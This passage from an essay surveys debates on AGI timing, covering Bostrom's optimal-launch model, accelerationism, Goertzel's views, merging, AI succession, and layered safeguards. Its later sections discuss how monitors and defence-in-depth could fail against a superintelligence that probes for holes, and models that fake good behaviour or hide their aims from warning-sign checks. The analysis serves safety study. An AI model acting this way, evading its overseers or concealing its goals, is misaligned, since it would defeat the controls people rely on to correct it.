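| AGI would certainly end these deaths, and only people now alive count | 0.75 percentage points |
| AGI has a 50% chance of ending them | 0.38 |
| AGI has a 10% chance of ending them | 0.075 |
| AGI would certainly end them, but ten future people count for each person alive | 0.07 |
| AGI has a 50% chance of ending them, and ten future people count for each person alive | 0.03 |

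The calculation gives the death of an 80-year-old the same weight as the death of a child. This is reasonable if AGI would have given both centuries more, but much less so if it would have given the older person only a few extra years. The threshold also differs between people, because waiting a year exposes each person to their own chance of dying in that year. That chance is below 0.1% for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. For someone with a 5% chance, waiting makes sense only if it cuts the risk from AGI by about five percentage points.

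If cryonics, More's former business, works, people who go into storage this year would lose much less by waiting for a safer AGI. But hardly anyone signs up, so cryonics would do very little to reduce the total harm from delay unless it became common.

### What happens when future people count

Nick Bostrom argued in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* that humanity could support an immense number of happy lives if it eventually spread through space, and that every year of delay loses some of them. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because extinction would lose all of them. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a year's delay would lose about a billionth of that future. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of ten million years.

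More can still reply to someone who accepts this reasoning. Humanity could die out in some other way while it waited, perhaps from an engineered disease, and future people would lose as much from that as from hostile AI. If the chance of such a disaster were 0.1% a year and AGI would remove it, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, however many future people one counted. Anyone who cares mainly about future generations should therefore find this a better reason for haste than ageing, provided AGI would remove the other dangers.

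### Bostrom's 2026 model

More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asked what would be best for people who already exist. Philosophers call this a "person-affecting" standpoint. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation and who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects the comparison of AGI with Russian roulette, which Yampolskiy and others have made, because someone who refuses to play is safe.

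Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years, limited by accidents and other remaining causes of death. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, that threshold would fall to 33%.

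In reality people could also wait and launch later, when the risk was lower. In his next model, everyone has the same chance of dying each year, *m*₀, until AGI arrives. He sets it at 1/40, or 2.5%. After a successful launch it drops to *m*₁, or 1/1,400. The risk of extinction is *p*₀ at the start, and safety research reduces it by the same proportion every year. If that proportion is *g*, and *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), the wait that gives people the most expected years of life is

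*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. As in the break-even calculation, the wait ends when another moment of safety research no longer saves more life than people lose by waiting.

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
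| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 31 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

The paper gives 14.3 years instead of 31, a misprint that one of Bostrom's readers found. The longest waits occur when the risk is very high and safety research progresses slowly. Waits are shorter when research is fast, because people soon have most of the benefit, and when it achieves almost nothing, because they gain little by waiting.

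Bostrom then adds complications, some of which greatly change the best launch date. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice in his table is to launch immediately. If people care 3% less about each successive year of the future, they should wait 29 years. If life after AGI would also be twice as good as life now, they should again launch immediately. If extra years also matter less to people who already have many, the best wait is 4.4 years, and the risk of extinction at launch is still 48%.

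Bostrom's figure for the yearly chance of dying overstates the harm of waiting. A 2.5% chance each year gives people an average of 40 more years only if they die at the same rate at every age. Only about 0.75% of people alive today die each year, because most of them are young. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, Bostrom's figure makes it best to launch once the risk has fallen to about 19%, while the 0.75% figure makes it best to wait until the risk is about 6%. A starting risk of 20% would then justify waiting about eleven years instead of eight months, or slightly less if one allows for people growing older while they wait.

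In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that safety research will speed up once researchers have an AGI to study, because until then they can work only on its predecessors. In his example, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the following year, then more slowly. If AGI is five years away, and the risk starts at 20% and research reduces it by 5% a year until AGI arrives, the best pause lasts about nine months. If people could also bring AGI forward, it would be better to have it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

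This strategy works only if people can safely study an AGI before they release it, and if the lessons still hold afterwards, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt. Somebody also has to be willing to stop. Bostrom thinks a company with a clear lead could use that time for safety work, but he puts any current lead at only a few months. He also warns that a pause could go wrong, for example by coming so early that people conclude it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would have helped. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

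### Whose interests count

Bostrom's critics object most strongly to the standpoint he chose. In the discussion under his paper, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that, besides more good years for themselves, living people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another reader thought that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

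Bostrom answered that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics. He wanted to find out what follows from it, as one of several moral theories that each get some weight in a "moral parliament". This is a fair defence of the analysis, but readers can't base a decision about AI on the analysis alone unless they give the other theories no weight. One reader tested the effect of giving them a little. He took the case with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, and supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. The best wait rose from eight months to eleven years, and people could still expect about 1,000 years of life.

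The comparison with surgery also fails on consent. A heart patient chooses to risk only his own life, but whoever launches a superintelligence would be deciding for everyone, including people who would rather have their 40 years. Bostrom replies that we can work out which choice serves people's interests without settling who should make it. That is true, but the size of the benefit doesn't give a company the right to impose the risk.

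Other critics reject the choice between AGI and death from old age. Wood (2026), in *Removing the pressure to rush*, argues that people would feel less pressure to hurry if experiments showed that treatments could substantially lengthen the healthy lives of middle-aged mice. He works part-time for the foundation behind these experiments, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but it fits Bostrom's model well. Bostrom says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they would face no more risk of death during fifty years of extra safety research than they now face in less than ten years. Both More and the people who want a long pause therefore have reason to support investment in longevity research.

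### Effective accelerationism

In 2022 two pseudonymous Twitter users coined the name "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, for the view that people should speed up technological progress and leave markets to find uses for it. One of them, Beff Jezos, turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, the founder of Extropic. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he says the movement aims to follow the "will of the universe", by which he means a supposed tendency in physics towards larger and more intelligent civilisations that extract more energy.

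Some old Extropians welcomed effective accelerationism. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, whose writer discovered extropy in the 1990s, treats the new movement as something similar. An e/acc statement in Memia's *Symbiotic extropianism* says that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that intelligence and life need not remain biological. Transhumanists who hope to upload their minds could agree with that. But More's argument is about particular people who will die if nothing changes. If brilliant machines flourished after everyone now alive had died, some e/acc supporters could call that a success, whereas for More's purposes it would be a complete failure.

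The proactionary principle also requires people to weigh the harm a technology could do, so it could in theory justify a restriction. E/acc has a much stronger presumption in favour of going ahead. People can want faster AI without accepting e/acc's physics. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett disagrees with most effective altruists about slowing AI down but shares their aim of using evidence to do as much good as possible.

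### A risk nobody can measure

All these calculations need an estimate of the risk, and sceptics say that nobody can defend one. One reason, given in a reader's comment on the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, is that people don't know which of the many possible kinds of mind AGI will have, or how deadly that kind would be. The estimates in this debate range from 2.6% to over 90%, while the break-even threshold is less than one percentage point. The calculations also depend on how much a year of waiting would reduce the risk, which is even harder to estimate than the risk itself.

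This objection weakens More's conclusion, but he is still right that anyone who wants a long ban should address the 62 million deaths a year. To show that delay would lose more lives than it saves, More would need to know how many lives it would save, which he doesn't. He also has to guess how likely AGI is to cure ageing. Supporters of a short pause have the same problem, because they have to assume that an extra year would achieve enough to justify the deaths.

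The objection that nobody can defend an estimate of the risk matters less for Yudkowsky, since he thinks the risk is so high that its exact size hardly matters. But if only existing people count and safety research makes no progress, Bostrom's simplest timing model says people should launch immediately at a 95% risk and never launch at 99%. Yudkowsky can avoid this result by counting future people or by expecting research to make progress. The objection is also a problem for people who think the danger is exaggerated, because it applies to an estimate of 0.5% as much as to one of 50%.

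Without a usable estimate, people tend to go back to arguing about who bears the burden of proof, which More's principle was supposed to replace with a fair comparison of the harms on each side. Those who want to wait can say that humanity can end a delay if it proves to be a mistake, but can't undo extinction. More can reply that deaths during the delay can't be undone either.

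## The case for growing together with AI, or being succeeded by it

Ben Goertzel shares More's view that delay kills people. In 2010, commenters on his blog told him that building an AGI without a proof of its safety amounted to killing everyone. He replied that anyone who avoids creating a beneficial AGI because of speculative worries is "killing my grandma", since AGI could cure diseases and lengthen lives. He also thinks developers can address the danger itself by bringing up an AGI to care about people, much as parents bring up a child.

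### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

The remark about his grandmother comes from an essay against what Goertzel called the "Scary Idea" of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. He had held the title of director of research there while the institute helped fund OpenCog, his open-source AGI project. In the essay, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) reprinted, he defines the Scary Idea as the claim that progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He said he had never seen a clear argument for this claim, so he constructed one and answered each premise.

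| Premise of the Scary Idea | Goertzel's answer in 2010 |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people | Fairly plausible, though great intelligence might bring empathy with it |
| Human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon drift away from them | Human values already vary and keep changing, so they are probably robust |
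| Beyond a certain level, an AGI would probably improve itself too fast for anyone to stop it | Possible, but only once it was obviously as clever as a very clever person, and the way there would be fairly gradual |
| A takeoff like that would probably end badly unless the AGI was provably friendly at the start | Nobody knows the odds, and experiments with early AGIs will show what they depend on |

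He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. The proof would need a mathematical definition of friendliness, but people understand their values mostly through experience and empathy, which are hard to write down. He proposed that researchers build "artificial toddlers", robot butlers and characters in video games, and study their ethics as well as their intelligence. Humanity could then decide together whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology.

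Fifteen years later he had given up on the pause. Goertzel's *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, calls halting development "next to impossible by this point". He has also become more definite about speed. In Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 debate, he expects human-level AGI in about 2029 and something well beyond human level six to twelve months after that. This leaves humanity very little time to decide anything together, so most of the lessons would have to come from systems still less capable than people.

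### What shapes an AGI's values

In the 2025 essay, Goertzel says three things shape how an AGI turns out: its cognitive architecture, who owns it, and the work it does while it is learning. He wants an architecture that has compassion among its top goals and that tries to understand itself and others. He thinks this is safer than training a system to predict text and then adding software that lets it act. He wants the AGI to learn by helping people in schools, hospitals and laboratories. He would spread ownership among thousands or millions of people, because he thinks a single company or army is more likely to give it a narrow goal such as profit or victory.

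Yudkowsky's side starts from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that goals and intelligence can vary independently. Goertzel called it "dishonest" in the debate but didn't quite deny it. Shapira split it into three questions: whether a very intelligent system with horrible values could exist at all, whether a large share of possible systems would be like that, and whether people would actually build one. Goertzel said that such a system probably could exist and that he wasn't sure about the second question. He thinks only the third matters, because developers will start from human culture and human purposes rather than pick a mind at random.

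This is a reasonable way to narrow the dispute, but his evidence for a link between intelligence and kindness is thin. He points out that mammals are cleverer and warmer than reptiles, and that humans, who are cleverer still, sympathise with a wider range of creatures. But mammals also feed and protect their young, which explains their warmth at least as well. Humans also run factory farms, which is some evidence against the link.

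His other evidence is that training can influence the values of language models. If the same methods can make a model either kind or cruel, that supports the orthogonality thesis. Goertzel's comparison with parents has the same problem. He says someone could raise a child to be loving, or raise it "like an attack dog". The comparison works only if a given level of intelligence is compatible with both characters, because upbringing would hardly matter if intelligence reliably produced compassion.

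Goertzel mostly relies on upbringing to make AGI safe, and he is frank about the limits of what he has shown. He told Shapira that he had a fairly rigorous mathematical argument that a compassionate superintelligence with the right architecture would probably remain compassionate as it rewrote itself. He had tried and failed to show that a nasty one would become kind. He had also failed to prove that goals would be stable in a system of barely human-level intelligence, which can't simulate the effects of changing its own code nearly as well as a superintelligence can. His theory therefore provides the least coverage of the period between the first AGI and superintelligence, which he considers the most dangerous.

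Goertzel's own experiments had only begun to test the idea. His team's OmegaClaw program combines a language model with a symbolic memory and can rewrite parts of its own code during a conversation. It sometimes misinterprets users' requests or disables itself, so the team has it test changes on a copy first. At the time of the debate, the program didn't yet have the goal system that was meant to make it benevolent. Goertzel's claim that building a compassionate AGI was "probably not that hard" was therefore a prediction about a design that nobody had tested.

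A reader commenting on Goertzel's essay points out that Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to current techniques. Goertzel thinks language models alone will never become AGI, so his design might fall outside their claim. But the design includes language models as a component, and he hopes to train neural networks with a different learning procedure. MIRI's argument would still apply to whatever thinking such networks did.

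Goertzel and Yudkowsky also disagree about who should own AGI. Goertzel's greatest fear is that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin will each control an early AGI and race to improve it. Wide ownership would make that less likely, but it would also give early AGIs to anyone who wanted to do harm with them, and in 2010 he said that this worried him a lot more than a sudden takeoff. He doesn't think the world will get a benevolent global government in time, so he would rather accept that risk than leave AGI to those three leaders. He also has a stake in the outcome, since his own group is trying to build AGI. When asked whether he would double the speed of everybody's AGI research, he said yes, because he expected his group to get there first.

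At least one prominent safety researcher has moved in Goertzel's direction. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, ran a British government programme that aimed to make AI safe through mathematical proof, an approach Goertzel criticised in 2024 as potentially very dangerous. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple explains his turn towards moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and puts his P(doom) at 5%. If moral realism is correct, a superintelligence might discover what is right, but it would still need to care about it.

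### Concessions on both sides

Vita-More doesn't think people and machines need to share all their values, since even old friends don't. The Human+ AI Project describes the alternative as alignment that is "adaptive, cooperative, and open-ended". In January, the Zoom discussion turned to "bilateral alignment", in which people also make concessions to machines. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of the recording, reports the argument that AI systems express preferences, which may be enough to give them some moral claim on people, whether or not they are conscious. It also reports the argument that lasting relationships need some slack, because people stop trading with anyone who always takes as much as possible.

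People outside transhumanism have reached similar conclusions. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?* (2025), the entrepreneur Emmett Shear and Séb Krier of Google DeepMind discuss whether controlling advanced AIs could become something like slavery if the AIs are beings with their own values. According to Mindplex, Kurzweil expects people to begin treating AIs as conscious regardless of scientific proof. If he is right, people will make some concessions to AIs out of sympathy, possibly including AIs that have no feelings.

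Academics use the similar phrase "bidirectional alignment" for something less radical. *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, based on a review of more than 400 papers, counts helping people and societies adapt to AI as part of alignment, alongside the usual task of fitting AI to human values. This doesn't require bargaining with a machine. It is close to Vita-More's advice on merging with AI, which Turing Church summarises as "adapt, discern, and adopt".

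A society can work without shared values if its members accept shared rules. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) applies this to machines. An AI would follow standards suited to its role, such as general-purpose assistant, and everyone with a stake in those standards would negotiate them. This answers Vita-More's point about friends better than demanding complete agreement does. But people keep to such rules partly because others can punish them if they don't, and nobody could punish a superintelligence they couldn't restrain.

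Bilateral alignment therefore depends on what people could still bargain with. Economists' standard reason for optimism is comparative advantage, which means that both sides can gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. Suppose a machine can make 100 chips or 100 loaves in an hour, and a person can make one chip or ten loaves. If the person bakes for an hour and sells the loaves for half a chip each, they get five chips instead of the one they could have made. The machine gives up five chips for the loaves, whereas baking them itself would have meant making ten fewer chips.

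The example compares trading with leaving each other alone, but omits the possibility that the machine would gain even more by taking the person's flour and oven. Even without theft, people might not earn enough from trade to live. If a machine could do a person's work for a dollar a day, nobody would gain by paying the person more than a dollar, and food and housing cost more than that.

People who own land, power stations or shares could live on the income without working, as long as the machines respected property. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson argued that people should care more about whether robots obey the law than about whether they share human values. Machines would need laws to deal with one another, and might find it convenient to apply the same laws to people. History is only partly reassuring, because colonists often had excellent property law among themselves and still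 took land from the people who already lived there.

At first people could demand terms from a strong position, since they control the electricity, the chip factories and the off switch. But once a machine had outgrown those constraints, it would keep the bargain only if it cared about people or about keeping its word. To make it care, people would still have to solve the alignment problem, which the bargain was meant to avoid.

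### Merging, enhancement and emulation

Bargaining would matter less if people merged with machines, as Kurzweil has predicted for decades. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he forecast human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps both dates. He expects that in the 2030s microscopic robots will connect the outer layers of the brain to computers in the cloud, eventually expanding human intelligence millions of times over. On this view, people wouldn't lose control to superintelligence because they would be superintelligent themselves.

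His reasons are partly personal. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces his interest to grief for his father, whom he expects technology to bring back in some form. It quotes him calling a person a "mind file" with no backup, but says nobody knows how to collect memories from a living brain.

Both sides of the debate have long accepted merging in principle. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) opens with points of agreement, including enhancing people by merging them with technology, although Luke Muehlhauser then ran the Singularity Institute. The two sides disagree about whether merging can happen in time. Kurzweil allows sixteen years between human-level AI and the Singularity. Goertzel accepts Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI, but has told him that things will move much faster once AGI can improve itself. If Goertzel is right, superintelligence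 will probably arrive before the robots that are supposed to let people keep up with it. Neuralink's first brain implant had 1,024 electrodes for a brain of about 86 billion neurons.

Merging also leaves the alignment problem unsolved. If a person's intelligence grew a millionfold through machinery in the cloud, the original brain would do about a millionth of the thinking. Whether the combined being still cared about its family would depend almost entirely on the machine part. Mindplex reports that some speakers at the January event suggested merging as a safer path if nobody could align powerful AI, but that Yudkowsky remained sceptical.

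He is more hopeful about making people smarter. According to the summary by Stellar Moments, this is because many humans start out friendly, and others can tell whether an attempt to make them smarter has worked. He doesn't think a weak AI's good behaviour can offer the same assurance. Friends and colleagues know a person's character from years of living and working with them, and they could watch for changes during the enhancement.

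Sandberg has long championed whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a particular human brain in software. In 2008 he and Bostrom published a technical roadmap for it. It would require scanning a brain in enough detail to work out how its cells affect one another, then simulating all of them on a computer. In January, according to the same summary, he called this slow, messy and expensive, but thought that cheaper data centres would make it more feasible. An emulation would have human quirks and values, at least at first.

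In Yudkowsky's version, as Stellar Moments describes it, about a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploaded people would modify one member, watch what happened, and continue only if that person still seemed trustworthy. In this way they might eventually become clever enough to solve the alignment problem.

Uploads are a better starting point than any AI, but the advantage shrinks with each step. The hundred uploads would know what an unmodified person is like, and nobody would have comparable experience of a mind ten times as clever. People are also good at hiding their intentions, and some change a great deal when they gain power. Paranoia might help, particularly if the hundred were different people and not copies of one. The technology is also a long way off. In 2024 scientists published a wiring diagram of a whole adult fruit fly brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly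 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram leaves out much of what a working simulation would need. Yudkowsky's hope depends on his ban, because without it AI would almost certainly reach superintelligence first.

### Successors

Some futurists don't think humans have to survive. The best-known image of this view comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose *Mind Children* (1988) describes intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. Parents expect their children to outlive them and don't usually consider this a disaster. Moravec thought people could feel the same way about machines that succeeded them.

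Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher and old friend of Goertzel's, was more worried. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted a war between "Cosmists", who would want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who would want to stop them. He thought the war would kill billions of people, but he still leaned towards the Cosmists.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told a conference in Shanghai in 2023 that succession by AI was inevitable and that people should prepare for it rather than resist. Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and media company, would accept only a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that a person would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. A paperclip maximiser would not meet that standard, and Faggella has supported international governance of AI partly because a careless race could produce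 an unworthy successor.

Some of those who talk of mind children don't want people to disappear. Giulio Prisco, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Mindplex, wrote in a comment under Goertzel's essay that giving birth to such minds is "our cosmic destiny and duty", but he expects the universe to provide for both them and us. Goertzel would like to become a "transhuman superbeing" himself and would like ordinary humans to continue for as long as any of them want to.

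The disagreements so far are mostly about facts, such as whether training can produce an AGI that is kind. Someone could settle all of them and still not know what to think about succession. Suppose we knew that the machines would be conscious, happy and kind, that they would flourish for a billion years, and that the last humans would die peacefully after choosing not to have children. Moravec would see the machines as humanity's descendants and consider this outcome a success, while others would see the end of almost everything they cared about.

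The argument for accepting such a future is that thought, feeling and kindness are what matter, whatever body they occur in, so preferring one's own species looks like a prejudice. The opposing argument is that most people think it is acceptable to care more about their own children than about equally deserving strangers, and attachment to humanity could be justified in the same way. Learning more about AI won't settle this disagreement.

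Peaceful succession is the easiest version to defend. A person can welcome a new kind of descendant without accepting that anyone may kill existing humans to make room for it. Comparing AIs to humanity's children doesn't justify such killing, since people condemn children who murder their parents.

Whether a particular successor is worthy still depends partly on facts. In Shapira's *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, the guest, Lumpenspace, gives a 30% chance that superintelligence will supersede humanity and is content with that. He sees no value in a universe full of paperclips either, but he is sure a superintelligence would find that goal too boring to pursue. Paperclips bore humans, who evolved to enjoy variety. Lumpenspace also says that nobody can predict how a superintelligence would think, so it is hard to see how he can know what would bore it.

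Whether an AI successor would be conscious is harder to settle. At an online colloquium in December 2025, the transhumanist philosopher David Pearce argued that machines couldn't become conscious without new physics, Turing Church reports. If he is right, a civilisation of brilliant machines would have nobody to enjoy it, and humanity would have given up its future for nothing. No accepted test could show whether he is right, so a successor might seem worthy in every way people could check and still feel nothing.

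Elon Musk brought the subject to a much larger audience on 5 October 2026, when he wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then hands over to it. Musk had used the same image in 2014, but then he hoped humans were not just a bootloader for digital superintelligence.

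The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the new post terrifying because he took it to mean that the richest man in the world was ready to replace people with machines. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes this reply and a similar reading from Dean Ball of OpenAI. The post doesn't say what should happen to people after the handover, but a bootloader has nothing to do once the main software is running, so Marcus's reading is natural. Musk also has more power than almost anyone to act on such an idea.

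Émile Torres, a philosopher and a leading critic of transhumanism, objects mainly that hardly anyone wants this future. Torres writes that approximately 8.3 billion of the some 8.3 billion people on Earth don't want superintelligence or any other digital posthumans to take over. The objection is serious, even though the figure is rhetorical. Advocates may reply that people would change their minds if they understood what was being offered. Torres very much doubts this, because most people have no wish to live as software or to fill the galaxy with it. Torres also complains that advocates have hardly considered how the transition from human to machine rule would go. The essay's title raises the possibility of war, as de Garis did, but Torres supports only debate and persuasion in response.

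Torres applies the objection to some people who want humans to survive. The scenario *AI 2040* describes humanity willingly handing power to "virtuous" superintelligences, which then run a utopia. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supports the plan, wants scientists to have enough time to solve alignment first. Torres calls him and Yudkowsky pro-extinctionists because, on Torres's account, they hope people who wish to become digital beings will eventually do so.

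This stretches the word, since a person who chooses to be uploaded has not agreed to anyone else's extinction. The Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026), written for a meeting in New Orleans, similarly conflates the two when it warns of an "influential fringe" that advocates "altering or replacing humanity itself". Vita-More and Kurzweil want to alter humanity but would be appalled to see it replaced. The consent objection still applies to them if enhancement becomes impossible to refuse, for example because nobody can earn a living without it.

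## The case that imperfect safety can be enough

In the January discussion, according to Stellar Moments, Anders Sandberg argued that messy AI systems with unclear, changeable objectives work more like human brains. Nobody can prove such a system perfectly safe, but he thinks approximate safety might be good enough if people surround the system with several layers of protection. He would also like people to enhance themselves, but his answer to the danger doesn't require that or a machine with perfect values.

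Societies already let surgeons and airline pilots work without proof that they are safe. Patients and passengers rely on training, supervision and colleagues who can step in, and on the limit to how much harm one person can do. A superintelligence could do far more harm, so the other protections would have to be much better.

Sandberg also thinks people could at least agree on minimal values such as survival, even if they disagree about the rest. Hostile governments that would never sign a long list of values might sign a short one, and testers would have less to check. But agreement doesn't solve the problem of getting those values into a machine, which MIRI considers fundamental. A short list may also leave out too much. For example, an AI whose only goal was to keep humanity alive might lock everyone up forever.

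### Slices and holes

The psychologist James Reason developed the "Swiss cheese" model to explain accidents. Each safeguard is like a slice of cheese with holes, and an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of nuclear power, where operators need reliable plants but also surveillance and emergency plans in case something fails.

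For AI, the layers in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) include a good safety culture, information security, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also recommends controls outside the model, such as controls on training data.

Sandberg had already applied the idea to humanity as a whole. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) divide protection into prevention, response and resilience. If terrorists planned to release an engineered virus, the police might stop them. If they released it anyway, doctors might contain the outbreak. If that failed too, people in isolated places might survive and rebuild. The paper concludes that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three layers.

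Suppose an AI company has four safeguards, and each misses 10% of dangerous failures. If the safeguards fail independently, only one failure in 10,000 gets through all four (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), so together they work very well even though each is mediocre. But if 5% of failures have a cause that defeats all four, about 5% get through, which is 500 times as many. Adding twenty more safeguards with the same weakness would hardly change that.

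The chance of disaster also depends on how often dangerous failures occur. The table is based on an assumed one-in-five chance each year of a failure that would be catastrophic if nothing stopped it.

| | Layers fail independently | 5% of failures defeat every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures that get through | 0.01% | about 5% |
| Chance of disaster each year | 0.002% | about 1% |
| Chance of disaster over 50 years | 0.1% | about 39% |

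Sandberg concedes that layered safeguards will eventually fail, and says the practical question is whether people can build enough layers. The expected time until a disaster depends on the yearly risk: it would be 50,000 years at 0.002% and a century at 1%. Neither risk level provides the permanent guarantee of safety that Yampolskiy says is impossible.

Shared weaknesses also change which improvements are worth making. The EA Forum's *Defense in depth* explains that when the layers are independent, halving the share of failures that any one layer misses halves the total risk. If 5% of failures defeat every layer, the same improvement to one layer achieves almost nothing, while halving that 5% nearly halves the risk. For the 50-year risk in this example to be as low as 1%, only about one failure in a thousand could defeat every layer. Sandberg therefore has to assume that safeguards will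 very rarely fail for the same reason, or that dangerous failures will be much rarer than one every five years.

### Why safeguards might fail together

Dung and Mai checked seven techniques for making AI safe against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the cheapest techniques are training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. These three share nearly all their weaknesses. A sudden jump in ability could defeat them all, and so could an AI that learned early in training to fake good behaviour.

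Some other combinations look better, such as debate with representation engineering. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. In representation engineering, researchers find the internal patterns that go with concepts such as honesty, and alter them. Dung and Mai think each technique covers most of the other's weaknesses, though nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model. Both could still fail if the good behaviour an AI learned in training didn't carry over to new situations, a weakness shared by six of the seven techniques.

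The analysis is exploratory, and its ratings come mostly from argument, so it can't establish whether the proportion of failures that are shared is 5% or 0.1%. It also leaves out monitoring, safety tests and government controls, which might fail for different reasons. But those layers can also have a common cause of failure. A company racing a competitor may shorten its tests, understaff its monitoring team and lobby against regulation at the same time.

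*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises the Swiss cheese model on similar grounds. According to the paper, safety science has moved beyond the model because the model assumes that failures are random, whereas a system's structure strongly affects where risks arise. It is better to design the hazard out. For an AI that does accounts, this might mean giving it access only to the accounts, so that nobody has to rely on a monitor to notice when it does something else.

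### An opponent that looks for the holes

Yudkowsky objects that a superintelligence would search for gaps in the safeguards rather than fail at random. A safeguard that stops 90% of accidental failures may stop nothing if the superintelligence knows which 10% it misses. Even if it had to guess, it could try many times. If each attempt had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of getting past all four layers, 10,000 attempts would give it about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

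People might stop it long before then, because failed attempts leave traces. If they noticed the third attempt and shut the system down, its chance of success would have been only about three in 10,000. So the value of the layers against an intelligent opponent depends heavily on how many attempts it can make before people react. Sandberg's approach looks promising against an AI that is clumsy or only slightly cleverer than its guards, but much worse against one that can find the holes and needs only one attempt.

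Better tools for reading an AI's thoughts would help the guards, but Yudkowsky doubts they would help enough. He compares using them to playing a clever game against an alien whose mind you have learned to read, but who is smarter than you and keeps getting smarter.

Anthropic has described a strategy called "Bumpers", in which developers have many chances to catch a misaligned model and return to an earlier step when they see serious warning signs. The strategy depends on the hypotheses that the warning signs will disappear after a reasonably small number of rounds and that a model without warning signs is very likely to be aligned. Anthropic isn't certain of these hypotheses. Yudkowsky's side would dispute the second, because a model that had learned to hide its aims would also show no warning signs.

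An intelligent opponent also weakens the resilience layer. A virus doesn't go looking for survivors on remote islands, but a hostile superintelligence could.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, apply the cheese model to the whole problem. Humanity survives if progress in AI stalls, if people ban dangerous systems, if powerful AIs have harmless goals, or if people can reliably detect and disable the harmful ones. But they doubt that people could keep detecting and disabling harmful AIs for thousands of years, even with help from other AIs. Safeguards might usually be ready in time, but occasionally a new ability would appear before anyone had a safeguard against it, and the risk from those periods would add up.

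The layers can also undermine one another. In the paper's example, a safeguard stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans more powerful systems, and in 2040 one of them gets past the same safeguard and destroys humanity. This argument could count against preventing almost any accident. A less drastic conclusion is that companies should have to publish their near misses, so that a ban could come before a city is destroyed.

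None of this is a reason to have fewer layers. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that no single brilliant idea will make AI safe, so people will need many partial protections. Yudkowsky could accept that and still conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence, because he thinks the protections would fail even together. Sandberg thinks they might hold, and nobody has the figures needed to work out from the cheese model which of them is right.

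### Bombs, viruses and malicious users

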